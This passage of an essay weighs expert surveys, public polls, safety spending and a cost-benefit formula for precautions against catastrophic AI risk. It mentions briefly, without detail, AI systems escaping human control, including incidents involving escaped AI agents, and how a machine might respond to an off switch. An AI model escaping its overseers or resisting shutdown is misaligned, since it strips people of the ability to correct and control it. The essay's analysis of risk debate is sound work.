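Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These dates fit Etzioni's results well, but Müller and Bostrom had also asked about consequences. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

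Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, since a person can expect a danger late in the century and still think it serious, but they overstated their evidence. An outcome that is "on balance bad" might be mass unemployment. Only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers had answered, and on average they gave an existential catastrophe an 8% chance.

In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said everyone agreed that the risk should be judged by data, but he didn't explain how a question about dates could measure that risk.

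### Asking about extinction

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, asking them directly about the danger from AI. Alexander cites the 2024 round in his essay on corporate plots.

| Year | Respondents | Chance of human extinction or something similarly bad | Want society to prioritise safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median 5% | 49% |
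| 2022 | 738 | Median 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Over half gave at least 10% | 72% |

The answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to different respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the simplest version, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Another version asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, even though the outcome can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all.

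Questions about dates had the same problem. Respondents in 2023 collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same.

The apparent rise from 5% to 10% in 2024 is therefore no larger than a difference that wording alone made a year earlier. Researchers clearly don't have a precise probability in mind. But the typical answer wasn't close to zero for any version of the question, and it would have been if most researchers thought the danger absurd.

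Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. A respondent who had never considered it may feel that 0% is arrogant and write 5%. This probably happens, but it can't easily explain why the share of respondents who want more safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022.

Low response rates are another problem. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. The invitations said little about the content and offered payment, which should have made people with strong views less overrepresented. But if worried researchers were still twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up half of the respondents even if they were only a third of those contacted.

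Self-selection can skew a survey's results. In an extreme example from *Views on AI Existential Risk*, people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of about 50% before it began, roughly three times the researchers' average.

### What worries researchers most

Existential risk seems a much smaller concern when researchers are asked what one thing worries them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey that put this question to people who had written AI papers and drew 4,260 usable replies in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Asked about the overall balance, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

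O'Donovan and his colleagues infer that researchers see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the answers don't support so strong a conclusion. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and regards a flood of fake news as certain may well name the fake news. The 3% also leaves out another 4% who named alignment and control, although losing control of AI is the main route to the catastrophe in question.

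Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still think it might end in disaster. In Grace's 2023 survey, about two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise Grace's surveys for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The criticism is fair, because someone who has spent ten years improving image recognition knows a lot about neural networks but may never have thought about how a machine would respond to an off switch.

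*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety concepts. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned.

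Some sceptics might worry if they read more about AI risk, but we can't conclude that sceptics in general would, because people who find a subject silly tend not to read about it. For the same reason, those who know most about astrology are more likely than average to believe in it.

By 2026 more of the concern was about the near future. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for the research to be slowed yet.

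In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

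Signatures and quotations come from people who chose to speak, so they can't show what the average researcher thinks. But they do show that outsiders aren't the only ones worried.

### What the public thinks

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Of those polled, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

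The 73% is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will threaten human survival could reasonably be "somewhat concerned". When pollsters asked 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 27% said yes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, points out that only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those two issues.

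Perhaps these voters don't quite believe what they told the pollster. They may also feel that politicians can do nothing about the risk, or have more immediate worries, such as rent. Other poll answers are also hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) describes a poll in which most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day, but 61% thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence, so more than one in ten must have said both. Both answers could be right, since a machine can be dangerous without being cleverer than people at everything, but probably few of the people who gave them had that in mind.

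Wording also affects how much concern the public reports. In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In 2023, when YouGov asked about AI alone, 46% were concerned, even though AI is only one technology among many.

Concern about extinction has also become partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had lived through the same three years of progress in AI, so many people were probably adopting the view of their own political side. In a poll later that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of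 Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Broader attitudes have changed less. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

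The Quinnipiac poll also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Public opinion shows that governments have room to act, but it is poor evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

### How large the response has been

In the *State of AI Report 2025*, the investor Nathan Benaich put the combined budgets of eleven American AI safety organisations at about $133 million for the year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly 3,000 times as much, and much of it was for AI.

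The comparison is unfair in some ways, because it leaves out safety teams inside AI companies, university researchers and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and because data centres cost more than salaries. But even if the true figure for safety were ten times higher, the ratio would still be 300 to one. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. A small budget doesn't prove that more money would help, since someone has to have good ideas for spending it. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that a large share of the world's resources has gone to fears about superintelligence.

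Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose information. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York passed a similar law that December, and the European Union has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in every 26 minutes. Congress has passed nothing comparable, although Sanders wants it to ban superintelligence.

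In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% of the foreign policy specialists the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

Companies have also made promises, including the accord that executives signed at the White House, but nobody can enforce most of them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, and it dissolved the team within a year. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on their plans for keeping superhuman AI under control, and none got better than a D. The institute campaigns on AI risk and grades strictly, but a company with a convincing plan would have good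 reason to publish it.

### The case that the response is too small

When the Future of Life Institute published its next set of grades in December 2025, Russell said he was looking for proof that companies could keep the yearly risk of losing control of AI below one in a hundred million, in line with what regulators expect of nuclear reactors. Instead, he said, executives admit that the risk might be one in ten or even one in three, and they can't justify or improve those numbers.

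The comparison shows how unusual the situation is, because no government would license a reactor whose own builders gave it a one in ten chance of a meltdown. Engineers can calculate the risk from a reactor, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a superintelligence. Until somebody does, Russell's standard would in effect be a ban. He might accept that, since he signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition.

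Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it would be unacceptable. That June, he had started LawZero, a nonprofit to design AI that explains the world without pursuing goals.

### The case that the alarm is too great

Pinker thinks the fear can itself do harm, and the subtitle of his September letter calls doomerism possibly "counterproductive". He gave his reasons in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). People have limited money and attention, and every imaginary danger uses up some of both. People who expect the world to end may stop trying to improve it. Leaders who fear a hypothetical catastrophe may do something terrible to prevent it. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President Bush justified by saying that America couldn't wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud.

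The Iraq war was justified as a precaution against weapons that didn't exist, and it killed well over a hundred thousand people. Something similar could happen with AI if a government bombed a rival's data centres because it wrongly believed that they were about to produce a superintelligence. This is an argument against violent or irreversible precautions, but not against paying researchers to study how to control AI or letting inspectors into a laboratory.

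Pinker also cites the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. But some of those countries benefited from repairs that software companies had made for all their customers, so the waste is hard to measure.

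Newport worries that talk of superintelligence distorts how people deal with the AI they already have. He calls the idea a fairy tale but thinks chasing it can still cause harm. For instance, a government that expects a godlike machine within two years might waive environmental rules for data centres to get it first, and be left with the pollution if the machine never came. O'Donovan and his colleagues are similarly concerned that a debate about extinction puts off ordinary people who want a say in how AI affects their work and privacy.

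These costs are real, but they depend on what people do about the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is serious could oppose the same foolish policies, and many safety advocates do oppose a race to build superintelligence first.

### When a precaution pays

Both sides are arguing about whether precautions are worth their price, and a simple formula shows what they need to estimate. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* its cost. On average the precaution prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it pays if

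p > C / (L × r)

Suppose a precaution costs $1.2 trillion, about 1% of what the world produces in a year, and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or $125,000 for each of 8 billion people. The precaution pays if *p*, the probability of the catastrophe without it, is above 1.2 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 1.2%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

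| Change | Precaution pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Cost is $120 billion | 0.12% |
| Cost is $12 trillion | 12% |
| Loss is $100 trillion | 12% |
| Loss is $100,000 trillion | 0.012% |
| Precaution removes half the risk | 0.24% |
| Precaution removes 1% of the risk | 12% |
| Precaution removes 0.1% of the risk | It never pays |

The size of the loss is the easiest part of a cost-benefit calculation to abuse. American regulators will spend roughly $13 million to prevent one death, and at that rate the death of everyone alive would be a loss of about $100,000 trillion. Someone who also counts people who might otherwise live in the future can make the loss as large as they like, until almost any precaution is worth its cost at almost any probability of disaster. Because such a calculation could justify anything, it is safer to assume a modest loss and see whether the precaution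 is still worth its cost.

The cost includes whatever people give up, so a long halt to AI that delayed cures for common diseases could easily cost more than $12 trillion. By this reckoning, only someone who put the danger above 12% should want such a halt.

The share of risk removed is the hardest number to estimate, and it can be negative. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of removing a fifth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a fifth by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. On average it removes 0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 20% = 4% of the risk, and the threshold rises from 1.2% to 3%. If the two chances were equal, the treaty wouldn't be worthwhile even if catastrophe were certain. Amodei and Yudkowsky both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about a halt largely because they estimate this share differently.

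Cheap precautions are much easier to justify. If another $10 billion of safety research removed 1% of the risk, it would be worth the money at any probability of catastrophe above 0.1%.

Officials sometimes set such thresholds by instinct. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed national security specialists in 2026. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at the most they would accept for pushing ahead to keep America in the lead. The survey closed before the year's best-known incidents involving escaped AI agents.

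### Whether the probability means anything

The formula is useless if *p* is made up, and Pinker thinks it is. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built a superintelligence. In his November essay, Pinker makes fun of Alexander for putting the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which would make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

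The spread of the estimates supports him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (LeCun) through 20% (Bengio) to above 95% (Yudkowsky) and 99.9% (Yampolskiy). Some of these people mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of control, but that difference can't explain a factor of 10,000. Estimates that disagree this much are too unreliable to guide decisions.

But Pinker's joke about Rubio undermines his objection a little. The 2028 nomination will also happen only once, and there is no long record of comparable cases to count. People still bet on it, and we can check a forecaster who gives many such events a 20% chance by seeing whether about a fifth of them happen. However, the nomination will be settled in 2028, whereas nobody could ever collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

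Forecasts by people with good records are the closest available check on estimates of the risk. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster, someone who had done unusually well at predicting world events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%. The 1.2% threshold lies between the two, so the groups would disagree about the precaution in the example but agree about the extra safety research.

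The superforecasters' record on AI itself is less impressive. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The specialists gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Misjudging the speed of progress doesn't prove that they misjudged the danger, since they may have expected people to keep advanced AI under control. But anyone who gave a low estimate of the risk in 2022 because advanced AI seemed far away now has a reason to raise it.

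The better reply to Pinker is that nobody can avoid the question by refusing to estimate the probability. A government that accepts the example's other figures but turns down the $10 billion of research is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.1%. It needs some reason to be that confident, and "nobody knows the probability" isn't one. A government that imposes a ruinous halt likewise needs a reason to be confident that the chance is high. Someone who has no idea what *p* is should prefer precautions that make sense for most values of *p*, such as safety research, outside testing and the ability to slow down later.
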